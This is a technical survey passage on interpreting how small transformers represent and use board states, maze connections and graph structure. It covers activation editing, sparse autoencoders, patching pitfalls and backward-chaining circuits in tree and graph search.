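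Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the view that these models learn the board. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without supervision. The models had also learned similar board features, so the original result is unlikely to be peculiar to one architecture. But many local rules could produce representations from which the board can be read, so the finding does not settle how the models compute their moves.

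The two views are largely compatible. One set of rules could update a few squares after each move, and another could check a few squares to see whether a move is legal. If both sets used the same stored discs, changing one disc would affect every rule that involved it, and the edits would work just as they do. Rules that used the list of moves instead of the stored board would be harder to reconcile with the edits, because they would still favour moves that were legal before the edit.

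The models may instead store only what they need to tell which moves are legal. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Vafa and others found that sequence models tend to group states that permit the same next moves. An edit scored only on the next move cannot detect this grouping. A better test would switch from one board to another that has the same legal moves now but different ones after the next turn, and then let the game continue.

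### Activations that no real input would produce

Every edit puts the network in an unusual state, where the edited activations represent a different maze from the one in the prompt. Its response may therefore reveal little about what it does on ordinary inputs. Patching does not fully avoid this problem because, although each set of activations comes from a real run, the combination may never occur in one.

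This objection is strongest when an edit only disrupts the output, and weaker when the output fits the new state in detail. For example, a damaged Othello network would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the right set of legal moves for 1,000 impossible boards.

An edit may fail because it produces a vector that later layers cannot use. Using smaller edits, differences of means, or activations from real runs makes this less likely.

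### Backup copies and self-repair

Like the extra copies of a fact mentioned earlier, redundant components can hide an effect. Suppose two attention heads each copy a connection to the path, and later layers need only one of them. Ablating either head alone then has no effect, but ablating both makes the network lose the connection. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

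Barez and colleagues cite redundant pathways as one reason researchers rarely find a small part of a network that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The parts they identify typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Testing components together can reveal backups, but the number of possible groups quickly becomes too large to test them all. Rerunning the probe in later layers after an edit can also show whether the old state has returned. If it has, the edit did not last, and an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the network uses that state.

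### Dormant pathways

In *subspace patching*, a researcher replaces only the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how such an edit can succeed for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway that plays no role in ordinary runs.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate is 1 if a connection exists and −1 if it does not, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real input, but later layers would open the passage if it became positive. A maze without the connection gives (−1, 0), and a maze with it gives (1, 0). Now suppose that the researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The sum of the coordinates has to change from −1 to 1, and the patch divides this change equally between them:

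(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now positive, so the route changes as if the connection existed. But that coordinate never carries any information, and the network doesn't use the coordinate that stores the connection. From the changed route, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction stores the connection and that the network uses it.

Replacing the whole vector exposes the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the route unchanged. A direction that has a much stronger effect than the full vector it belongs to is therefore a warning sign. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, since such a search favours dormant coordinates. The difference of means in this example is (2, 0), which correctly has no effect. A probe is somewhat less safe, because its training data don't constrain the weight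 on a coordinate that is always 0.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most researchers would consider good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. The reply weakens the claim that subspace patching often misleads, but the arithmetic in the example still holds. Comparing a partial patch with the full one takes little work and remains a sensible check.

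### Maps that can match any algorithm

Some researchers use interventions to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They look for an *alignment map*, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For a maze, the variables might be the connections, the current cell and the goal. The researchers then swap the value of one variable between two runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

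Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any function. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible map can relabel them freely. It can assign each combination of variables that a swap might create to activations that happen to produce the required output. In one experiment, the researchers achieved 100% success with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

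The result applies when researchers place no limit on the map, so it does not undermine every successful edit. A linear map has far less freedom to relabel activations. The work of Nanda and colleagues, which replaced a non-linear probe and a gradient search with the addition of a single direction, is therefore especially valuable for the Othello case.

However, a linear edit would fail on a network that stores the maze in a non-linear form, even if the network used that maze at every step. Researchers who allow a more flexible map should run the same search on an untrained network and test the fitted map on states they did not use to fit it. If the search also succeeds on the untrained network, the success comes from the map.

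## Switching maze connections on and off

In December 2024 Spies and colleagues reported that they could change a maze network's route by editing single connections in its activations, which earlier attempts with linear probes had failed to do. They found attention heads that bring the two cells of a connection together at one token, and features that represent single connections, which they edited to change the route. They revised the paper in March 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR lists it as a workshop poster.

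### Stan and Terry

The researchers trained many networks on depth-first mazes and chose the best one for each of two kinds of position encoding. One, Stan, adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token at that position. The other, Terry, uses *rotary* encoding, which rotates the vectors an attention head compares by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, and leaves the embeddings unchanged. The result of the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the sequence.

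| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Learned | Rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Length of each residual stream vector | 512 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Stan has 262,144 more parameters than Terry, which is exactly the size of a table with one 512-number vector for each of 512 positions.

The training mazes were fully connected 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 mazes, both placed inside a 7×7 grid. Training therefore covered every cell of the grid but never included a maze that filled it. A full 7×7 maze has 48 connections, twice as many as a full 5×5 maze, so its prompt is much longer. Only the networks with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with more connections than the training mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had already noted on their poster that newer models with relative position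 encodings performed much better on unfamiliar maze lengths.

### How a connection reaches its semicolon

Each connection in the adjacency list ends with a semicolon, one token after its second cell and three tokens after its first. Spies and colleagues found that three of Stan's eight first-layer heads, and all four of Terry's, attend from each semicolon to one or both of these cells. The heads copy information about the cells into the semicolon's residual stream, where later layers can read both ends of the connection.

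Stan's heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. One step through the maze changes one of the two numbers by one, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. Head 3 tends to attend to the even cell and head 7 to the odd one, so together they cover both. For (1,1) ↔ (1,0), head 3 attends three tokens back to (1,1) and head 7 attends one token back to (1,0). If the prompt gives the cells in the opposite order, the two heads swap distances. Head 5 more often splits its attention between the two cells, and it sometimes stands in for head 7. The division is less clear in Terry, where heads seem to specialise in even or odd cells within certain regions of the grid.

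The researchers also worked out how Stan's heads select these cells. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from the earlier one. In head 3, the semicolon's query matches the keys of even cells best. At every fourth position, where the semicolons are, the position vectors add a preference for tokens one or three places back. Position narrows the choice to the two cells of the latest connection, and the cells' identity determines which one each head reads.

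In long adjacency lists, Stan's heads attend to the wrong cells after position 100, looking five and seven tokens back to the two cells of the *previous* connection. In a full 5×5 maze, the last of the 24 semicolons is at position 96, so the error begins about where those training lists end. Stan's training may have included few semicolons at later positions. If every later semicolon collects the connection before its own, these heads never collect the last one in the list. That would lose only one connection, so it can't be the whole reason Stan fails on longer mazes.

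### Rewriting the activations as features

A connection could lie along any direction in a semicolon's 512-dimensional residual stream. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate such features. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning an activation vector x into a list of feature values z:

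z = φ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc and the vectors b_dec and b_enc come from training, and the function φ sets most of the values to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation vector from the features:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training usually minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) calls SAEs of this kind the leading technique for splitting activations into features. Suppose one feature with a value of 5 rebuilds a vector as well as three features with values of 4, 3 and 2. The penalty is 5λ for the single feature and 9λ for the three, so training favours the simpler description.

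Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after the first layer. Each SAE had 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. They trained the SAEs for about a million steps with a sparsity weight of 0.01. Some features in an SAE can stop responding to any input, so the researchers used ghost gradients to keep them trainable. On average, 20.9 features were active at a time in Terry's finished SAE and 28.4 in Stan's.

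The 7×7 grid has only 84 pairs of neighbouring cells, so most of the 2,048 features must represent something other than connections. The most common kind was active across many tokens and hard to interpret. The researchers suspect that a stronger sparsity penalty would suppress it.

### Picking out the connection features

To find which features stand for connections, the researchers first compared the features of mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections. The relevant features did not all change by the same amount, and changing a connection can also change the correct path, which activates features unrelated to the connection.

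For each connection, the researchers then trained a *decision tree* to predict from the feature values at the corresponding semicolon whether the connection was there. They used 10,000 examples per connection, half with it and half without. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. The questions in the finished tree show which features predict the connection.

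In Terry, one feature per connection was enough to predict the connection almost perfectly. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). Stan's trees each needed two features. One was specific to the connection, and the other, feature 1422, appeared in every tree. The researchers describe feature 1422 as a fairly generic semicolon feature.

A second SAE trained on Stan produced the same two-part code. This is a useful check because two SAEs could describe the same network differently. *Methodological disaster zone*, a discussion on Stanford's website, points out that even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity does not determine the features uniquely.

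Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan needs two features because it doesn't fully separate the maze from information about position. This fits the fact that Stan adds position vectors to its residual stream and Terry does not. But Stan also has twice as many heads per layer, and the study describes only one network of each kind in detail. Two networks with the same position encoding might also have turned out differently.

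They also use the two-part code to explain the earlier failures with linear probes. In a network like Stan, the direction a probe learns for a connection could include part of the generic semicolon feature. Adding that direction would then also disturb the semicolon feature.

This is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that the failed edits changed activations only at the marker that opens the path, where the published 2023 probes read the maze. The copies of each connection at the semicolons would then have stayed intact, and later layers could have kept using them.

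Spies and colleagues could have tested their explanation by editing Stan and Terry along probe directions, or along differences of means, at the semicolons. They report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much the SAEs were needed. In Terry, a simpler method might have found the same directions, because each connection has its own direction and 512 dimensions have room for all 84 without overlap. The researchers' main complaint about probes was that they require choosing facts in advance, but their own method requires this too. The SAE learns its features without labels, but the decision trees need a label for every connection.

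### Checking that the heads produce the features

The attention heads and the SAE features came from separate analyses, so the researchers checked whether they match. They first calculated what Stan's three heads write at a semicolon:

v = Σ a W_OV t

For each head and each of the connection's two cells, t is the cell's embedding, W_OV is the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and a is the attention weight averaged over 100 examples. The sum covers all six head-cell pairs. The researchers then compared v with the connection's SAE direction using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

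The researchers reported excellent agreement for Stan, but only after combining the two features in its code. They subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature's direction from the specific feature's direction, choosing 0.6 because it gave the highest similarity. This choice inflates the score somewhat, but since the same number applies to all the connections, it could not by itself make each connection match the heads' output for that particular pair of cells.

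The second check used activation patching, which needed fewer assumptions. It allowed for the feed-forward network's contribution to the residual stream before the SAE reads it, and for the possibility that a feature might not point in exactly the direction that the heads write. In prompts that contained a connection, the researchers replaced one head's output at the connection's semicolon with that head's average output over 500 examples without the connection. They then measured how much the connection's feature changed.

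In Stan, the heads that the attention patterns had suggested for each feature did affect it, and they divided the grid in the same way. In Terry, patching had clear effects but no clear pattern, so it is harder to tell which head produces which feature. The researchers scaled each head's results so that its largest effect counted as 100%. The results therefore show which connections a head affects most, but not whether one head matters more than another.

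These checks explain where the features come from, but they leave open whether later layers use them.

### Opening a passage in the 3×3 maze

The 3×3 corridor from the first section makes a good example of such an edit. Its origin is (0,0) and its target is (2,0), and the correct route has six steps:

```
(0,0)──(0,1)──(0,2)
                │
(1,0)──(1,1)──(1,2)
  │
(2,0)──(2,1)──(2,2)
```

Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat (0,0) and (1,0) as connected. The prompt still lists the same eight connections. At each of the eight semicolons, the edit adds (a − z)d to the residual stream, where d is the direction of the feature for (0,0)–(1,0), z is the feature's current value, and a is its new value. The prompt does not list this connection, so z should be 0 at every semicolon, and the edit adds the same vector, ad, each time. If the network uses the stored connections, it should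 now write (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), which crosses a wall in the prompt's maze but is correct for the edited maze.

The other three walls are less useful or no use at all:

| Added connection | Shortest route in the edited maze | What the unedited route would show |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0)–(1,0) | 2 steps | The edit failed |
| (0,1)–(1,1) | 4 steps | The edit failed |
| (1,1)–(2,1) | 6 steps, two equal routes | Nothing |
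| (1,2)–(2,2) | 6 steps, two equal routes | Nothing |

Adding the connection (1,2)–(2,2) opens a route along the bottom row to (2,0), but it takes six steps, the same as the route through the middle. A network that ignored the edit would therefore still write a shortest route. The same edit would be a good test if the target were (2,2), because it would shorten the route from eight steps to four.

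Depth-first mazes have no loops, so removing any connection on the route would cut the origin off from the target and leave no correct route to score. To test removal, the prompt has to contain an extra connection that creates a second route. In the example, the prompt would list nine connections, including (0,0)–(1,0), and the correct route would have two steps before the edit and six after it.

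### Adding connections and removing them

Spies and colleagues tested these edits on 200 examples for each connection feature. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a small dataset. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They made the change at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. An edit succeeded if the network behaved as the changed maze required, and they included only examples that the network had solved correctly before the edit.

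In Terry, adding a connection tended to work better than removing one, though the study gives Terry's success rates only in a chart. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. The removal result is not evidence about Stan's features, because the prompts for those tests, which included the extra connection, were longer than the sequences Stan could handle, and it failed on them even before any edit. The evidence that adding works better than removing therefore comes only from Terry.

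In the 35% of cases where the edit succeeded, Stan acted on a maze with one more connection than the prompt contained. When the prompt itself listed the extra connection, Stan failed. Since Stan can handle the extra connection after an edit, the failure is probably caused by the longer sequence, which moves later tokens to positions for which Stan's learned vectors are unsuitable. Spies and colleagues conclude that their models can reason about mazes with more active features than they met in training. For Stan, the evidence is limited to one extra connection in about a third of cases, and it does not show that Stan could solve much larger mazes.

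The strength of the edit also mattered. When the researchers set every added feature to 10, the edits were mostly less effective, as expected, since features differ in their normal range. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the highest value was about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 was more than twice Terry's maximum but below Stan's.

### Why adding may work better

Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. This is reasonable because the prompt lists connections but never walls, so nothing in it contradicts a connection that a researcher adds. When a researcher removes a connection, its two cells still appear side by side in the prompt, and later layers can attend to them directly and recover the connection.

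Adding a connection may also work better than removing one because the edit makes the added connection much stronger than an ordinary one. Removing a connection has an effect at only one semicolon, since its feature is almost always exactly zero at the others, while adding one has an effect at all of them. In a full 5×5 maze, the edit writes the new connection into 24 residual streams, each time at the highest strength recorded. A later head that spread its attention evenly over the semicolons would receive an ordinary connection at 1/24 of its strength and the added one at full strength.

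The two tests also use different prompts. A test of adding a connection starts from an ordinary maze, while a test of removing one starts from a maze with a loop, and neither network was trained on mazes with loops. It helps to count only the mazes that a network solved before the edit, but the two success rates may then come from mazes of different difficulty.

Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. In the first, researchers could add a connection at a single semicolon, with the same strength as a real one. If adding still worked better than removing, strength could not be the reason. In the second, they could remove a connection at its semicolon while also replacing the activations at its two cells. If removing then worked better than before, the cells in the prompt were probably acting as a backup.

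Turner describes a different maze-solving agent, which looks for cheese. When researchers took the difference between its activations in the same maze with and without the cheese and subtracted it, the agent ignored the cheese. Adding another vector drew it towards the top right corner. Subtraction is therefore not always the weaker edit, and the asymmetry in Terry may come from the format of the prompt or the way the researchers made the edits rather than from anything general about neural networks.

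### Whether any disturbance would do

The researchers count only mazes that the network had already solved, so an unedited network would score zero wherever the edit changes the correct route. Every success on such a maze is therefore an effect of the edit, but the feature's meaning may not have produced it. Spies and colleagues report no control in which they turned on random features or added random directions of the same size. Beckmann and colleagues, who cite the maze study as an earlier causal investigation, tested random edits of equal size in some of their experiments on the Manhattan model.

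The best argument that the edits worked as intended is that a random disturbance would seldom produce one particular new route. This argument is weaker for shortcuts through walls, because maze networks tend to cross walls when they go wrong, as jirpy often did. A network that had lost track of the walls and headed straight for the target would also take the route (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), and an edit at every semicolon could damage the stored maze enough to cause this.

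In the 3×3 maze, turning on the feature for (1,2)–(2,2) is useless as a test of that connection, but it is a simple control for the test of (0,0)–(1,0). A researcher could turn on this feature at the same strength and at the same eight semicolons, and check whether the network now goes from (0,0) to (1,0). If it does, the edit has weakened the walls in general. If the network keeps to one of the two six-step routes, and takes the shortcut only when the feature for (0,0)–(1,0) is on, the effect depends on which connection the feature stands for.

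Results for individual connections would also be useful, because an average over all connections could hide that some respond reliably and others hardly respond. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vary between inputs and sometimes go against the intended direction.

### How much the reconstruction score shows

To make an edit, Spies and colleagues replace the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and change one feature in it. The reconstruction must therefore preserve whatever the network needs. (*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* avoids this requirement by subtracting the chosen features from the original residual stream and leaving the rest unchanged.) To check the reconstruction, the researchers measured the network's average error per token in three conditions.

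| Residual stream after the first layer | Stan's error | Terry's error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.35 | 8.18 |
| Replaced with the SAE reconstruction | 6.35 | 8.18 |
| Replaced with zeros | 8.61 | 8.52 |

The reconstruction leaves the error unchanged in both networks, which the researchers take as a sign that the SAEs encode all the relevant information. This is fairly persuasive for Stan, because replacing the activations with zeros raises its error by 2.26. The same replacement raises Terry's error by only 0.34, even though zeros at this point in the network erase everything it has taken from the prompt and leave it unable to solve a maze. Terry's error is therefore a poor measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the maze.

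The size of the errors suggests the reason. Terry's parameter count fits a vocabulary of 60 tokens, 49 for the cells and 11 for everything else. If the error is the usual negative logarithm, a network that gave all 60 tokens the same probability would have an error of about 4.1, or 5.9 with logarithms to base 2. Both networks have larger errors than that even with their original activations, although they solve more than 94% of mazes.

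The average therefore probably includes many tokens that the networks never learned to predict. If training penalized only errors on the path, these are probably the tokens of the adjacency list, whose few dozen unpredictable connections would outweigh the handful of path tokens that matter. Comparing the share of mazes that each network solves in the three conditions would be more useful. The study does include an example in which Terry produces the same route with the reconstruction as before, and the successful edits are also evidence that the reconstruction preserves enough of the maze for the network to find a route.

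### One Stan and one Terry

The detailed results all come from one family of mazes and two networks, which the researchers selected for their high accuracy. Training a second SAE on Stan helps check whether a result depends on a particular SAE training run, but not whether it depends on how Stan itself was trained. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026), a maze study of a different architecture, shows why several training runs matter. It tested changes to attention on five independently trained copies of a network, using the same 1,000 mazes each time. Making one part's attention more diffuse lowered the average share of solved mazes by 3.7 percentage points, to 67.3%, but chance could easily explain this drop (p = 0.43). With only one copy, a drop of that size could easily have been mistaken for a real effect.

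No independent group appears to have repeated the edits on Stan and Terry or on new networks of the same kind. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes the study as showing that transformers construct causal world models for mazes, but it does so in a review of related work. When Spies and colleagues revised the paper in March 2025, they said they would release the code and data upon publication. A replication could train several networks for each position encoding, with equal numbers of heads, and include mazes with loops in the training data so that tests of removing a connection start from a familiar kind of maze.

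## How the stored maze is turned into a route

Editing a stored connection can change the route that Stan and Terry output, but this does not explain how they compute a route. Researchers have seen parts of this computation in maze transformers, though the most detailed account comes from a transformer that finds paths in small trees.

### Adjacency heads

Ivanitskiy and colleagues searched hallway for attention heads that help to predict the next cell. They used *direct logit attribution*. Because the final residual stream is a sum of what the layers add, researchers can calculate how far each head's output pushes the prediction towards the correct token. A head's contribution is the average, over many prompts, of

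R · (E(c) − r(c))

where R is the head's output after rescaling, E(c) is the embedding of the correct token c, and r(c) is the average embedding of all the other tokens. As an invented example with two numbers per vector, suppose that R is (1, 2), E(c) is (0.5, 1) and r(c) is (0, 0.2). The difference is (0.5, 0.8), and the contribution is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 in favour of the correct token.

The method measures only what a head adds directly to the prediction. A head could score near zero and still be essential if later heads use its output. A high score doesn't show that the network needs the head either, because other parts of the network may be able to replace it.

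Head 3 in layer 5, one of the heads that stood out, is what the researchers call an *adjacency head*. In 200 samples, it attended overwhelmingly to cells one open step from the current cell. It also attended somewhat to cells three, five or more steps away along the maze's passages. These are neighbours behind a wall, since any route between two neighbouring cells has an odd number of steps. The head therefore separates open neighbours from walled-off ones well but not perfectly.

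Even separating the open neighbours perfectly would not be enough to choose a step, because they include the cell the path has just left and, at a fork, any wrong turns. Another head, in layer 1, attends to the marker that closes the target section. The researchers suggest that a later head uses this to find the target, which comes just before the marker, but did not test the idea.

The *tuned lens* gives a rough picture of jirpy's prediction after each layer. It trains a linear map for each layer that converts the residual stream there into an estimate of its final form, which is then converted into token probabilities as usual. In 50 rollouts, the connected neighbours of the current cell gained probability relative to the other neighbours after layer 2, where the probes decoded the maze most accurately. However, like a probe, the map may pick up information that the network does not use.

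Both methods are consistent with a network that learns to avoid walls and follow corridors, but choosing a direction is harder. In 6×6 depth-first mazes, jirpy scored 86.7% on the first step and 98.0% on a random token of the path. On 7×7 mazes the figures were 60.2% and 88.3%. Even hallway, tested on the corridors it was trained for, scored only 71.5% on the first step and 93.0% on a random token. An origin in the middle of a corridor has two ways out, and an adjacency head alone cannot determine which one to take.

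This evidence is correlational. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say so about the attribution scores, and they left ablations of the heads to future work.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) took the analysis further on a simpler task. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then gives a goal and the root. The transformer has to write the path from the root to the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

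It works backwards from the goal, a method known as *backward chaining*. The following small tree has root r and goal g:

```
        r
       / \
      a   b
     / \
    c   d
   / \
  e   g
```

The path is r, a, c, g. The attention head in layer 1 copies each parent into the residual stream of its child's token, much as heads in Stan and Terry gather the two cells of a connection at the semicolon. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, heads that the researchers call *deduction heads* find the edge that ends in the latest node and copy that node's parent.

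| Layer | Edge that the head finds | Nodes now stored at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; it copies the goal | g |
| 2 | c → g | g, c |
| 3 | a → c | g, c, a |
| 4 | r → a | g, c, a, r |

The chain has reached the current position, r, and the node just below it is a, so a is the next step. Going backwards avoids forks because a node can have two children but only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical analysis of the same kind of task, also describes finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

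The number of layers limits how far this method can climb. The first layer gathers the edges and each later layer climbs only one, so a transformer with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, or five in this six-layer transformer. If the goal is eight edges below the root, the chain stops three edges short of the root. It has reached a node on the correct branch but does not show which child of the root leads there.

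### Using spare tokens for longer paths

The transformer partly gets around the limit by building other pieces of the path at the same time. It uses tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call them *register tokens*. At each one, the transformer selects a node in layer 1 and traces a path upward from there.

Suppose the path runs from the root n0 through n1, n2 and so on to the goal n8. After layer 4, the stored pieces might be these:

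| Token | Starting node | Stored piece of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | n8 | n8, n7, n6, n5 |
| A register token | n5 | n5, n4, n3, n2 |
| Another register token | n2 | n2, n1, n0 |

The last two layers can join the pieces at n5 and n2, which identifies n1 as the next step. This works only if the register tokens started from useful nodes. They come before the goal in the prompt, so they cannot attend to it, and their starting nodes depend mostly on their position. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6.

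When no suitable pieces are available, the transformer uses a cruder method. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children, especially those that have children of their own. At r in the small tree, this rule correctly scores a above b, because b is a leaf. At a, it correctly scores c above d. But the rule is only a heuristic, because it would choose the same nodes if the goal were d.

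### Testing the tree circuit

Brinkmann and colleagues tested these steps with probes and interventions. They report the probe results as F1 scores, which equal 1 when there are no missed or false detections and fall with either kind of error.

| Proposed step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 gathers each edge at the child's token | Probe before and after layer 1 | F1 rises from 0.11 to 1.00 |
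| Layer 1 copies the goal to the path tokens | Probe before and after layer 1 | F1 rises from 0.03 to 1.00 |
| Each later layer climbs one edge | Causal scrubbing | Nearly 100% of performance remains for paths of up to five edges |
| Register tokens store pieces of the path | Probe after layer 4 | F1 of 0.93 |
| The transformer uses these pieces | Patching the register tokens after layer 4 | No effect up to four edges, minimal at five, significant beyond |

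*Causal scrubbing* replaces an activation with one from another input on which, according to the hypothesis, it should mean the same thing. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 should write a, the node two edges above the goal. A researcher can take a second tree that also has a two edges above its goal but differs elsewhere, and insert the output of its layer 3 head. If that output carries only the identity of a, the prediction should survive. The score is

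(L(scrubbed) − L(random)) / (L(normal) − L(random))

where L is the average error and "random" means giving every token the same score. This is a stricter test than an ablation, because it checks what the activation represents as well as whether the network needs it.

For longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but it failed for the last two layers. Scrubbing those two layers made the model give confident wrong answers, which fits the view that they also join pieces of the path and look at child nodes. The patching experiment supports the same division between earlier and later layers, since the register tokens mattered only where the main chain was too short. Even there, patching did not account for the whole prediction.

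The circuit comes from one network trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. The format also gave each node separate tokens for its roles as parent and child.

### Why the circuit may not transfer to mazes

A depth-first maze is also a tree, but its connections have no direction. A network tracing the path back from the target could find up to four open neighbours at the target and up to three new ones at each later cell. It would have to follow several branches at once or find another way to tell which one leads to the origin.

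Backward chaining at one step per layer would also be too short for long routes. Stan has six layers, so it could trace only five steps, while a route in a 5×5 maze can have 24. Stan still solves nearly all of its mazes, so if it uses backward chaining, it probably also joins pieces of the route or relies on shortcuts. In the tree task, every step brings the goal one edge closer, so backward chaining has to climb the most edges to find the first step. That is consistent with jirpy's difficulty with first steps, but almost any search method would have the same difficulty.

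### Search in larger graphs

A transformer can search faster than one step per layer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next node on the way to a goal in graphs with one-way links and no cycles. They concluded that the successful ones store the set of nodes reachable from each node. If node 1 stores that it can reach node 3, and node 3 stores that it can reach node 5, the next layer can merge the two sets so that node 1 also stores node 5. The sets can double in size at every layer. By changing attention weights and inputs and tracking the effects, they found this algorithm in the trained transformers but not in an untrained one.

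Whether a transformer learned the algorithm depended on its training graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a transformer trained on them did poorly when it had to look further ahead. One trained on an even mix of distances, in graphs built to make shortcuts useless, was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested. But of the 14 copies trained for each maximum graph size, fewer learned the task as the size increased, and almost none did at the largest size. Larger transformers did not learn it more reliably. Letting transformers write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still struggled with larger graphs.

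*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains one way that training can lead to a shortcut. The task is to tell which pairs of nodes have a path between them. Ye, Fu and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links, and no more if its weights are non-negative. Each layer can triple the range. It matches two nodes whose known surroundings overlap, which doubles the distance, and then copies the second node's surroundings, which adds the original distance once more.

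If too many training graphs contain paths longer than the search algorithm can handle, training instead strengthens a rule that treats nodes with many links as connected. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of that kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in such a chain has nine links, which is within the two-layer limit of 3², so the failure was not due to a lack of layers. Removing graphs with paths longer than nine links from the training data allowed the transformer to learn to handle the chains.

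Neither algorithm could solve a maze without changes. Every cell in a fully connected maze can reach every other, so a set of reachable cells eventually includes the whole maze and no longer indicates which way to go. A maze network would also have to record distances or exclude routes that lead back through the current cell.

Graph size has a different effect when the graph is in the training data, as in the taxi task. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers on pairs of nodes from one fixed graph, labelled by whether a path leads from one to the other. Performance stayed steady on larger grids and improved on larger graphs made of a fixed number of separate chains. Their grids have one-way links, so a path exists exactly when no coordinate decreases from the first node to the second. A transformer can therefore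 answer by comparing coordinates, without tracing a path. This shortcut would fail on a grid with walls.

### Learning to look ahead without writing it down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, distinguish a network's ability to carry out a search from its ability to discover that search during training. They used star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave a central node and the target is at the end of one. The network had to name the first node on that branch without writing any intermediate steps. Each training run used only one branch length, so a network could not learn short searches first and then extend them.

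| Network | Longest branch on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt, with reasoning switched off | 7 |

Some language models trained on shorter branches could then handle branches of up to eight nodes, although direct training on branches of six or more had failed, so discovering the method was harder for the models than extending it. Models trained to write out the path back from the target solved branches of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates. This result looks more encouraging than those of Saparov and colleagues, but a star graph has only one path back from the target, while the searches their models wrote out had to keep track of many visited nodes.

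The mistakes suggest backward chaining. On branches longer than those in training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, named a later node on the correct branch in 95% of its errors. A chain that starts at the target and stops too early would produce this mistake. In most of the cases the small transformer solved, its attention also concentrated on the correct branch.

Maze training makes learning easier than this experiment does because it includes routes of many lengths and rewards each correct step. A network can learn from forks near the target before it handles distant ones. But it can also greatly reduce its errors just by following corridors, so training may do little to improve the few steps that require search.

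### Networks that see an image of the maze

*TACIT* (2026) describes a transformer that produces the solution to a maze image over a series of steps. In all 20 samples, the start, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step. The paper treats this as decisive evidence against a search that moves outward from the start, but such a search could take place within the transformer's eight layers before any of the path becomes visible.

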